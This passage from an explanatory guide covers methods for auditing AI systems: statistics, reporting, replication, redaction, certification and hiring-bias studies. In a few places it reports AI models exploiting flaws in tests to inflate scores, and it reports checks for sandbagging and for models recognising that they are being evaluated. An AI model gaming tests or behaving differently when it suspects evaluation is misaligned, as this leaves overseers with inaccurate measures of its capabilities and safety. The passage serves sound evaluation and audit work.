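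Auditors with only black-box access can run every task twice, once with a cue that it is a test and once without, and analyse the pairs in the same way as the two names. A large gap would show that the result depends on whether the model recognises the task as a test. A small gap would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model may have recognised the test both times. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results with a score for how recognisable the test is, and their method needs no access to a model's internals.

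When a model recognises often enough that it is being tested, auditors may have to conclude that they can't answer their question with that test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. Declining was more useful to readers than reporting a reassuring percentage would have been.

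### Official guidance

The network's document recommends that evaluators run several trials of each item, calculate in advance how many items they need, and report standard errors or intervals. They should read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and report any model output about being tested. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal problems in how the model is being served.

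Evaluators often adjust prompts until the model performs well. The network describes doing this on the same items that produce the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, using 70% to 80% of the rest to adjust the prompts, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. An auditor with 500 phishing requests would then have perhaps 125 for the final test, and the standard error of an 86% refusal rate would double to 3.1 percentage points. The network says these percentages are only a rule of thumb. Auditors who need precision should adjust their prompts on a small separate set and keep most of the items for the final test.

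The document leaves out the refusal tests mentioned earlier and other tests of how likely models are to behave in a certain way, such as the hiring audit, so auditors of behaviour have to adapt its advice themselves.

NIST's guidance is also incomplete. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft published in January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March, covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together, the random choice of replies and the choice of test items, and warns that prompt format and test conditions may add more. It treats the number of repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

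The Princeton researchers want repeated runs and systematic changes of wording to be basic requirements. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025 the models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. The researchers acknowledge that these findings are preliminary and cover few benchmarks. For an audit of a product that acts without supervision, the extra runs are probably worth their cost, because a customer's agent gets only one attempt at each task.

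Both documents leave out studies of uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something, such as plan a cyberattack. NIST released a separate draft on these studies on 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

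## Reporting the audit so that others can repeat it

The four-point gap between names A and B no longer looked like an adverse finding once the auditor accounted for the 500 résumés having been made from 25 templates. A reader who sees only the gap and the number of résumés can't notice the problem, and a second team that doesn't know about the templates can't repeat the analysis. The auditor has to include details like these in the report or in files published with it.

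### What published reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers on evaluating AI and worked out what an audit report should explain. They want auditors to say who they are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For each of these, they want auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations.

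The team then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each point, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The reports scored highest on limitations (an average of 1.30), what the auditors examined (1.25) and method (1.15). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 described the auditors' background.

Most of these reports came from companies describing their own models, which may partly explain the missing information about payment. But the seven from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute) also scored zero on that point. They appeared before AEF-1, whose checklist covers some of these ties. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a report that stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review.

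*Audit Cards* also calls for a statement of when the findings expire, which few auditors think to include. For the phishing chatbot, the auditor might write that readers should stop relying on the 86% refusal rate once the company fine-tunes the model, replaces the filter or offers the chatbot to a new kind of customer.

### What a report should contain

Government institutes and companies have begun to publish their own lists of what evaluators should report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes a minimum of five items: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Some fields have more detailed standards. STREAM covers tests for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, and *What do model reports say about their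 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is most useful on AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent's score depends partly on its token budget and on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. When the UK institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A report that gives the lower score without the budget would lead readers to underestimate what the model can do.

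The playbook also calls for auditors to report how they looked for misleading successes and failures, and how the cases they found affected the score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might delay its release. The model answered correctly, but the full result is less reassuring than the answers alone, because in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a comparison condition.

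OpenAI's closing list of what standards should require leaves out who chose and paid the evaluator and what the audited company refused to show. *Audit Cards* found reports weakest on these points. OpenAI is often the company being audited, so auditors should not treat its list as complete. The table below combines the proposals and adds what another team would need to repeat the audit.

| Part of the report | What a reader needs to judge the audit | What a second team also needs |
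|---|---|---|
| Question | The claim tested and the uses it covers | The original plan and every dated change to it |
| Auditor | Skills, ties to the company, who chose and paid | Someone who will answer questions |
| Access | What the auditor could see, for how long, and what the company refused | The terms on which another team can get the same access |
| System | Exact version, whether through the product or the developer interface, filters and tools | All settings, the system prompt if known, and the time of each request |
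| Test items | How many, who wrote them and how they are grouped | The items, or a way to apply for them |
| Procedure | Number of repeats, harness and budget | The code and the version of every program it uses |
| Scoring | The rule, the graders and their error rate | Every reply with its grades, and the graders' exact instructions |
| Results | Estimates with margins of error, exclusions and missing answers | The analysis script and the output it should produce |
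| Validity checks | Signs of shortcuts, leaked answers or recognised tests, and their effect on the score | The transcripts in question and the reason for each decision |
| Limits | What the finding doesn't cover and when it expires | A list of what the auditor withheld and why |

Auditors should keep these records from the first day, because they can't reconstruct many of them later. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to document each change to their prompts or scoring rules, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

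### Repeating the TikTok audits

Researchers have used bots that pose as users to study how TikTok's For You page personalizes its recommendations. Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) varied what their bots watched, liked or followed and measured how the recommendations changed. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat these studies. The work took them about nine person-months over five months.

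Mosnar and colleagues spent some of that time on details that the earlier teams had not supplied. The code from 2022 lacked essential parts, including a description of its database, and the link to the 2024 code didn't work. They couldn't always tell how long a bot was supposed to watch a video, and in places a paper didn't match its code. They also couldn't redo the original calculations, because they had no record of the videos the original bots had seen. Some of the earlier tests also had a design flaw: bots watched a smaller percentage of each video they were meant to like than of other videos, which gave TikTok the wrong signal.

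TikTok had also changed. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the layout of the web page changed several times during the new study. The 2022 bots had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok also banned five of the new bots during the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up there.

The new audit ran in January and February 2025. In each test, two bots with new accounts used TikTok's website at the same time. One was a control, and the other differed from it in one respect, such as its country, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed their creators. Each bot scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart. The team tested 16 such differences and also ran one pair of identical bots to see how much two feeds differ by chance.

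Several findings had changed since the earlier audits. Two users who behaved identically saw feeds about 35% similar in 2022, compared with 10% in 2025. The earlier teams had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, while Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. Watching more than 75% of a video used to make little further difference, but in 2025 bots that watched a video four times saw clearly more videos on the same subjects. The share of videos that matched a bot's chosen topics, about 36%, was still within the 30% to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

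The researchers then used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of the accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts, as they were for ordinary people who used only the website. TikTok's algorithm may therefore never have used them. That alone could make watching seem to have more effect than following, whether or not the algorithm had changed since 2022.

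The choice of metric mattered as much as the date. The team compared videos by their hashtags. A strict measure rates two videos that share two hashtags out of ten as 20% similar, while a lenient one rates them as 100% similar if even one hashtag partly matches, as "cat" and "cutecat" do. By the strict measure, feeds in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. Location seemed to matter much less by the lenient measure, which put similarity at about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

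Using another metric led to a different conclusion about what steers the recommendations. As TikTok learns a user's tastes, it tends to show less popular videos, so a fall in popularity can indicate personalisation. When bots liked videos or followed creators at random, popularity fell by 67%, against 18% for the controls. When they watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, against 38% for the controls, which would suggest that watching for longer made the feed less personal. Yet by the lenient hashtag measure, watching for longer had the strongest effect.

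That ranking rests on changes of one or two percentage points, and the team ran most of the tests only once. The study's evidence that watching now ranks above following is therefore weaker than its evidence that the method affects the result. Mosnar and colleagues have published their code and data, so other teams can apply any of these metrics to the 2025 recordings and to their own.

### Repeating studies of commercial models

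Software engineers often test how well language models write, translate or check programs. Like auditors, they often work with closed models. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024 and tried to repeat the studies that used OpenAI's models.

| Stage | Number of studies |
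|---|---|
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to supply complete code and data | 18 |
| Could be run, sometimes after repairs | 5 |
| Results matched in part | 2 |
| Results matched in full | 0 |

Angermeir and colleagues call these attempts reproductions, but the attempts were at best re-runs because the team collected new replies. It repeated four of the studies 30 times each, for about $30 to $40 a study, and part of the fifth 15 times for about $450. It then checked whether each published figure fell within the range that covered 95% of the repeats.

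The largest discrepancy was in a study of translating programs between programming languages. The original paper reported success with 79.9% of the programs written in Python, while the repeats ranged from about 46% to 55%. The paper named the model only as GPT-4, so the new team had to choose a version. Nobody can now tell whether the original figure was wrong or came from a different version.

None of the studies matched in full, but that test is stricter than it may seem. In one of the partly successful studies, 25 of the 32 figures fell within the range. If the figures are independent, even a perfect re-run would have about an 81% chance of missing at least one. Chance can't explain another study, in which 21 of 26 figures fell outside the range. Angermeir and colleagues also chose not to ask the original authors for help, though doing so might have got some of the studies that wouldn't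 run to work.

Most of the failures had ordinary causes. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, another 15 supplied too little to be useful, and eight didn't name the model they tested. Among the 18 that looked complete, the team found missing scripts, unstated software versions and mistakes in the code. Only model retirement, which affected at least four papers, was specific to commercial models.

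Badges did not reliably indicate which packages would run. Conference reviewers had certified some of the packages as "reusable", but a year later half of those didn't meet the requirements. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, inspected the materials of 640 papers without running them and found only 13.3% free of problems. Half of the badged papers from 2025 did not clearly identify the versions of their data, models or software.

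An auditor can prevent most of these failures with a replication package. For the phishing audit it would contain:

- the 500 requests, with a note of which ones share a template;
- every reply, unedited, with its time, version name and settings;
- the scoring rule and each grader's verdict on each reply;
- the code, bundled with the exact software it needs;
- one command that turns the stored replies into the 86% figure, and another that sends the requests again;
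- a licence that lets other people use all of this.

The audit's replication package should have separate commands for querying the model and analysing the stored replies, because only the second will still work after the company withdraws the model. Before publication, somebody who didn't work on the audit should run the package on a clean computer, using only the written instructions. The auditor should then deposit it in a permanent archive, since links to personal pages and code repositories often stop working.

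### What auditors may withhold

Some of that package may be unsafe or unlawful to publish. ISED recommends openness by default but distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the company, which may need full details of a flaw to fix it. An auditor can therefore withhold material from the public and still share it with trusted bodies or the company.

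| Material | Why withhold it | What to publish instead | Who can still check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks and weapons details | Criminals could use them | The type of attack, the effort it took and how often it worked | The company and government institutes |
| Real résumés or conversations | They can identify people even without names | Totals and invented examples | Researchers in a secure data centre |
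| Trade secrets | Competitors could copy them | The subject, and whether a conclusion depends on it | A second auditor bound by confidentiality |
| Held-out test items | Companies could train on them | How the auditor wrote and validated them, with a sample | A qualified team now, the public once the test is retired |

Auditors can also detect training on the test by publishing a sample of the held-out items. Suppose the phishing auditor releases 100 of the 500 requests, chosen at random. A year later, the new version of the chatbot refuses 97 of the 100 published requests (97%) and 352 of the 400 secret ones (88%). That gap is nearly four standard errors, so the company has probably trained the model on the published requests, deliberately or not, and the 88% is the better guide to how it treats new requests. Holding back only a few items would work less well because, as ISED points out,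 developers can use released items to generate more of the same kind and train on those.

Companies have more reason to misuse "trade secret" than other grounds for secrecy, because the label can also hide facts that are merely embarrassing. Redactions should therefore be visible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers can't tell from such a passage whether the auditor had more evidence. A numbered note at each gap could give the subject of the missing text, the reason for removing it, who asked for the removal, and whether the auditor thinks the text would weaken the conclusion. If the reason is temporary, such as a flaw the company is still fixing, the note should also give the expected time of publication.

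*Embedded Assessments* also compares summary reports with detailed ones. Detailed reports take more work and carry more risk of exposing secrets, but they let readers judge whether the company's proposed remedies are adequate. A detailed report with gaps is usually better than a summary that hides them, because readers can see where evidence is missing. Either format fails if the contract has an exit clause that lets the company stop publication, since the public may then learn only that a review took place.

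### Certifying results that readers can't check

Economists have dealt with a similar problem for years, because much of their best evidence comes from confidential tax, health and company records. Several leading economics journals have data editors, whose staff run an author's code before publication and compare the output with the tables in the paper. When the law forbids sharing the records, the journal's staff may be unable to do this. The records usually stay in a secure data centre, where approved researchers work on the centre's computers and the centre's staff inspect every result before it leaves.

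In France, an agency called cascad checks results inside such a centre. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues described the arrangement in *Science* in 2019. A cascad reviewer gets permission to use the same confidential data, runs the author's code in a copy of the author's workspace, and compares the results with those in the paper. The agency issues a certificate with a grade for how closely they match. Journals and readers never see the data, but they know that someone other than the author has obtained the same figures. The certificate doesn't cover the accuracy of the records or the choice of method.

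An AI audit could have a certificate of the same kind. The nearest proposal is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), under which the company and an oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a statement with required sections on what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. A certificate would add a check by someone who had no part in the audit. For the phishing chatbot, with invented results, it might look like this:

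| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Are the stored replies complete? | Yes; the company's log shows 500 requests from the auditor's account, and the auditor deposited 500 replies |
| Does the auditor's code give the published figure? | Yes; 430 refusals |
| Do new graders agree with the auditor? | On 97 of 100 replies chosen at random; the three disagreements went both ways |
| Does a re-run on the same snapshot agree? | Yes; 424 refusals, within the expected range of 419 to 441 |
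| Did the auditor follow the sealed plan? | With one departure, which the report discloses |
| What did the certifier not check? | Whether the requests resemble real fraud, and how the filter works |
| Who chose and paid the certifier? | An oversight body, from a fund to which all auditees contribute |

The range for the re-run is based on the earlier assumption that only 60 of the 500 requests get varying answers, each with an even chance of refusal. The standard deviation is then √(60 × 0.25), or 3.9, for one count and 5.5 for the difference between two counts. If both runs are done honestly, their counts should differ by no more than about 11 refusals 95% of the time. The certifier should calculate this range before the re-run.

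Regrading a random sample of 100 of the 500 replies would almost certainly expose an auditor who had misjudged one in ten. Even if only ten of the 500 grades were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Without a check of the company's log, an auditor could run the test three times and deposit the most convenient set of replies.

All of this would take little work for the phishing audit. For an assessment based on interviews and internal documents, like METR's at Anthropic, a certifier could confirm that the documents contain what the auditor attributes to them and that each redaction fits its stated reason. It could also ask a few of the same employees the same questions. Whether the evidence supports the conclusion would still be a matter of judgement, and the certifier should mark that line of the certificate "not checked" unless a second team has worked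 through the whole argument.

### New York's hiring-tool audits

New York City has required companies to publish audits since July 2023, but it has done little to check them. Under Local Law 144, employers that use software to score or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and gender, post the results, and include a notice about the software with the job listing.

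*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A visitor to a website with no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones would.

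Even when an audit is posted, readers can check the auditor's arithmetic but not the counts it is based on. The city's rules require a summary with the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, but not the records behind them.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller's review of the department's work covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the review, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

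Most revealingly, the state's auditors rechecked 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's article, reports that the city had found one problem and the auditors found at least 17. It adds that only three of 12 test calls about the law reached the right office. The 17 problems concerned compliance with the law, so they don't show that any of the tools was biased. As with the back-checks in Gujarat, the second review found far more problems than the first.

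The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. It would also help if the law required every large employer to declare each year that it used a covered tool, used none, or considered its tool exempt for a stated reason. A missing declaration would then be a clear breach, and inspectors could check a random sample of the declarations.

### Whether companies act on published audits

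Publication is also meant to press companies to fix what auditors find. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. It concluded that only some AI audits led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* provides the most direct evidence on frontier AI. Stephen Casper, who led the paper on black-box access, is one of its authors. The team collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company. Of those 211, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk.

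The team found no adequate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). It counted a response as adequate only if it was a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a new safeguard, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

This test is demanding because it counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a flaw promptly but didn't announce the fix, or announced it without crediting the evaluator. Companies sometimes have good reason to stay silent, since announcing a fix can draw attention to the flaw. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that work by the US and UK institutes, including tests of safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements in its systems. The 86% therefore measures missing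 public evidence. The share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower, but outsiders can't tell which of the others were fixed without an announcement.

An auditor can plan a follow-up to show what has changed since the audit. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that evaluators recommend a period for fixing each problem and then check whether the company has dealt with it. Under the proposal for independent verification organisations, the company would document what it did and why, and the verifier would retest the system and look for new faults caused by the fix.

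If the company responds to the phishing audit by adding a stricter filter, the auditor should retest with new requests, because the company may have tuned the filter to the old ones. The auditor should also ask the chatbot to write a few hundred ordinary business emails, since a filter that blocks every message mentioning a password would raise the refusal rate but also block legitimate emails from IT departments. The auditor can then add a dated page to the report with the company's response and both results. If the company doesn't reply, the auditor can record the date it asked for a response.

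## Combining audits and keeping their findings current

A follow-up test can keep an audit of one product up to date, but many readers have broader questions, such as whether language models treat job applicants fairly. Answering such questions requires combining the work of different teams. Researchers have published more than a dozen audits of hiring bias in language models since 2024. Some found that the models favour women and Black applicants, others found the opposite, and at least one found no reliable difference.

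### Why earlier audits did not add up

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, such as search engines and advertising systems. Twenty-five of the audits examined search, mostly Google's, but Bandy found little on Twitter, TikTok or LinkedIn.

Even on Google, the results were hard to combine. Several studies found that its search results leaned slightly to the political left. One of them also found that Google's ranking moved the average lean of a results page slightly to the right. Another found virtually no difference between searches for Democrats and searches for Republicans. All of these findings could be true, but they can't be averaged, because the first concerns which sources appear, the second concerns their order, and the third compares two kinds of search. Research on "echo chambers" was easier to combine because teams asked roughly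 the same question about Google News, Facebook and Apple News. They mostly found little sign of echo chambers.

*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) followed what happened after four well-known audits. The most successful was Gender Shades, a 2018 test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. One program misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. None of the companies disputed the findings. When members of the team retested the same companies' programs two years later, they found no significant differences between the groups. The question and the groups compared had stayed the same, so readers could see the change. The audits didn't settle whether the police should use such programs at all.

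The second audit concerned COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant a similar chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true if rearrest rates differ between groups. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group are rearrested, and 25 of 100 in another. The software labels 60 people in the first group as high-risk, of whom 36 are rearrested, and 30 in the second, of whom 18 are. The label is right 60% of the time in both groups. But the software wrongly labels 24 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested (48%), and only 12 of the 75 in the second (16%). More data would not settle which of these figures measures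 fairness.

Auditors in the other two cases were limited in what they could examine. Pymetrics, which screens job candidates with psychological games, passed an audit of its compliance with the four-fifths rule. The agreed scope did not cover whether the games predict good work or whether the software disadvantages groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire in city streets, resisted an audit, so researchers used police records and found that 86% of police responses to its alerts ended with no reported crime. According to a report that the company commissioned in response, somebody could still have fired a gun in those cases. A third team could not have settled the disagreement without the company's data.

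Geiger and colleagues conclude that audits should open a continuing public debate instead of trying to end one. That approach suits the argument over COMPAS, which is partly about values. Gender Shades suggests that auditors can also answer a narrow factual question, and answer it again later if they use the same measure.

### Gaps in the shared record

*Evaluation Cards* includes a public database that collects test results from companies, leaderboards and independent evaluators. By mid-2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test combinations, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold does not account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the disagreements.

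Readers usually can't find out what explains them. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacks at least one basic setting that another team would need to rerun the test, most often the temperature or the maximum reply length. None of the records for the 635 tests links to a preregistered plan or shows whether the test is still in use.

The database files each score under the exact part of the test and the scoring rule that produced it. For example, the 99.4% claimed for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of the test. Hiring audits need the same level of detail, because "racial bias" can refer to a difference in interview rates, scores or suggested pay.

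### What the hiring audits found

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas and had eight models score them. In *JobFair* (2024), Wang and Wu tested ten models for gender bias in several industries. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) describes a study of three models that ranked résumés, and HR Dive gives the study's main figures. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a large randomised experiment from 2025 on the combined effect of race and gender.

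Later teams changed the setting or the decision. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models the same yes-or-no question about 24,024 pairs of applicants (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues converted résumés to a standard Japanese format (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, 2026). Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026). Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings, decisions and rankings to see whether the form of the question changes the answer (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026).

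| Study | What the models did | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Scored applicants from 1 to 5 | Women moderately higher | Minorities generally moderately higher |
| Wang and Wu | Assessed résumés | Seven of ten models biased against men in at least one industry | Not tested |
| University of Washington | Ranked résumés | Female names favoured 11% of the time | White names favoured 85% of the time |
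| VoxDev | Scored résumés | Women favoured | Black men disadvantaged |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chose whom to interview | Women favoured, by up to 12 points | Black applicants favoured, by up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Said yes or no to a phone interview | From 1.9 points for men to 5.8 for women | From 2.1 points for White names to 3.0 for Black names |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Scored applicants from 1 to 10 | Women 0.16 higher | Not tested |
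| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher | Varied between models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rated, shortlisted and ranked | No reliable gap | No reliable gap |

These results use at least four different units. The 85% in the University of Washington study, for instance, is how often White names came out ahead, so a tiny but consistent advantage could produce the same figure as a large one.

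### Differences between models and between methods

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Gao and colleagues kept the applicants, names and question the same across models, and the racial gap ranged from 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names to 3.01 in favour of Black names. The margin of error on the first figure is about 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the range.

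Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, since every model from 2024 or later showed either no gap or one in favour of Black names. But their older generation is a single model, GPT-3.5, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave women and minorities higher scores. The two teams may have used different versions. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, cite a clearer case, in which two teams audited the same dated version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias and the other found neither, a difference that only method or chance could have caused.

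An audit's method can also change which model looks worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap in the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. On the Japanese résumés, Gemini clearly favoured women and Llama's gap was not statistically significant. The difference in language may have affected the results, or the ten-point scale may have revealed small preferences that a yes-or-no answer hides.

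Karvonen and Marks show how much the setting can matter. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the models they tested showed almost no gap between groups. Gaps appeared when they kept the warning and added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. An auditor who used only the simple prompt would have cleared models that favour some groups under conditions closer to real use. The wording of the job advertisement can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and reports that assertive language in the advertisement lowered women's scores. Most of that effect came from telling the model the applicant's group outright, so it may not carry over to tests that change only names.

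In the salary study, Keita and colleagues changed applicants' descriptions as well as their names. They described men with phrases such as "technical lead" and women with phrases such as "people manager", because people often describe men and women in these ways. When they gave both the same description, the name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimates for men in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap between men's and women's estimates. The finding doesn't contradict the studies in which women did better, because a model could recommend more women for interview and also suggest paying them less.

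Sometimes a gap has little to do with race or gender. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models that search for suitable résumés could react as strongly to edits unrelated to identity as to a change of race or gender. Auditors therefore need to compare against the effect of an edit that is unrelated to identity and shouldn't matter, such as a different hobby.

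Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the audit method. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minorities when they rated aid requests one at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models. They didn't find it, but their main test was too imprecise to rule out a reversal of the size first reported. A larger follow-up ruled out a ranking penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

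They also planted gaps in the data to check whether their test could detect them. The test estimated a gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error on the smaller estimate was too wide to distinguish it from zero. More audits that find nothing should include such a check, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the model is fair or the test is insensitive.

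New wordings of the question seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran found that the two groups had been attached to different applications. When they corrected for this, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. They conclude that audit results reflect the audit's design more than demographic bias. That goes too far as a general rule, since Gao and colleagues found that one fixed test produced opposite results for different models.

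Tests that ask chatbots for a score or an interview decision have mostly favoured women, but the results on pay have disfavoured them. The results on race vary too much to support a general conclusion.

### Résumé experiments on human employers

Economists and sociologists have a much longer record of comparable experiments on human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a smaller gap in the same direction.

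A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many such studies, which can establish patterns that no single experiment could. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Another review, of nearly all the experiments published between 2005 and 2020, found that discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

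The reviewers could combine the experiments because most of them measured the same outcome, whether an employer responded, and because employers' habits change slowly. An average over many employers is also relevant to applicants, who usually apply to several. However, these experiments cover only the first stage of hiring and don't measure who gets the job.

Researchers can choose different figures from the same experiment. Gao and colleagues give the gap in the Kline experiment as 1.6 percentage points, after adjusting for employer and occupation, and say that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is larger. Keita and colleagues give it as 2.1 points, which would make GPT-3.5 about as biased as the employers. Gaps in percentage points can also be confusing because their relative size depends on the callback rate. A gap of 3.2 points, as in the 2004 experiment, raises a callback rate of 6.5% by about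 half, but would raise a rate of 56% by only 6%.

Auditors can prevent much of this by publishing four counts for each comparison: the number of pairs in which the system accepted both applicants, neither, only the first, or only the second. Other teams can then calculate whichever measure they need and its paired standard error. Gao and colleagues report that in 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 accepted only the White name in 953 and only the Black name in 443, so anyone can recalculate the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

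### Pooling three audits

Suppose three audits of hiring assistants report gaps of +4, −2 and +1 percentage points, where a positive figure favours White applicants. Each has a standard error of 1.5 points. The simple average is 1.0. If all three audits are measuring the same true gap, and differ only by chance, the standard error of the average is

SE = 1.5 ÷ √3 = 0.9.

The 95% confidence interval then runs from −0.7 to 2.7, and a hurried reader might conclude that hiring assistants have little or no bias.

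But the three results are further apart than chance would usually put them. The standard check adds up the squared distances from the average, each divided by the squared standard error:

*Q* = (3² + 3² + 0²) ÷ 1.5² = 8.

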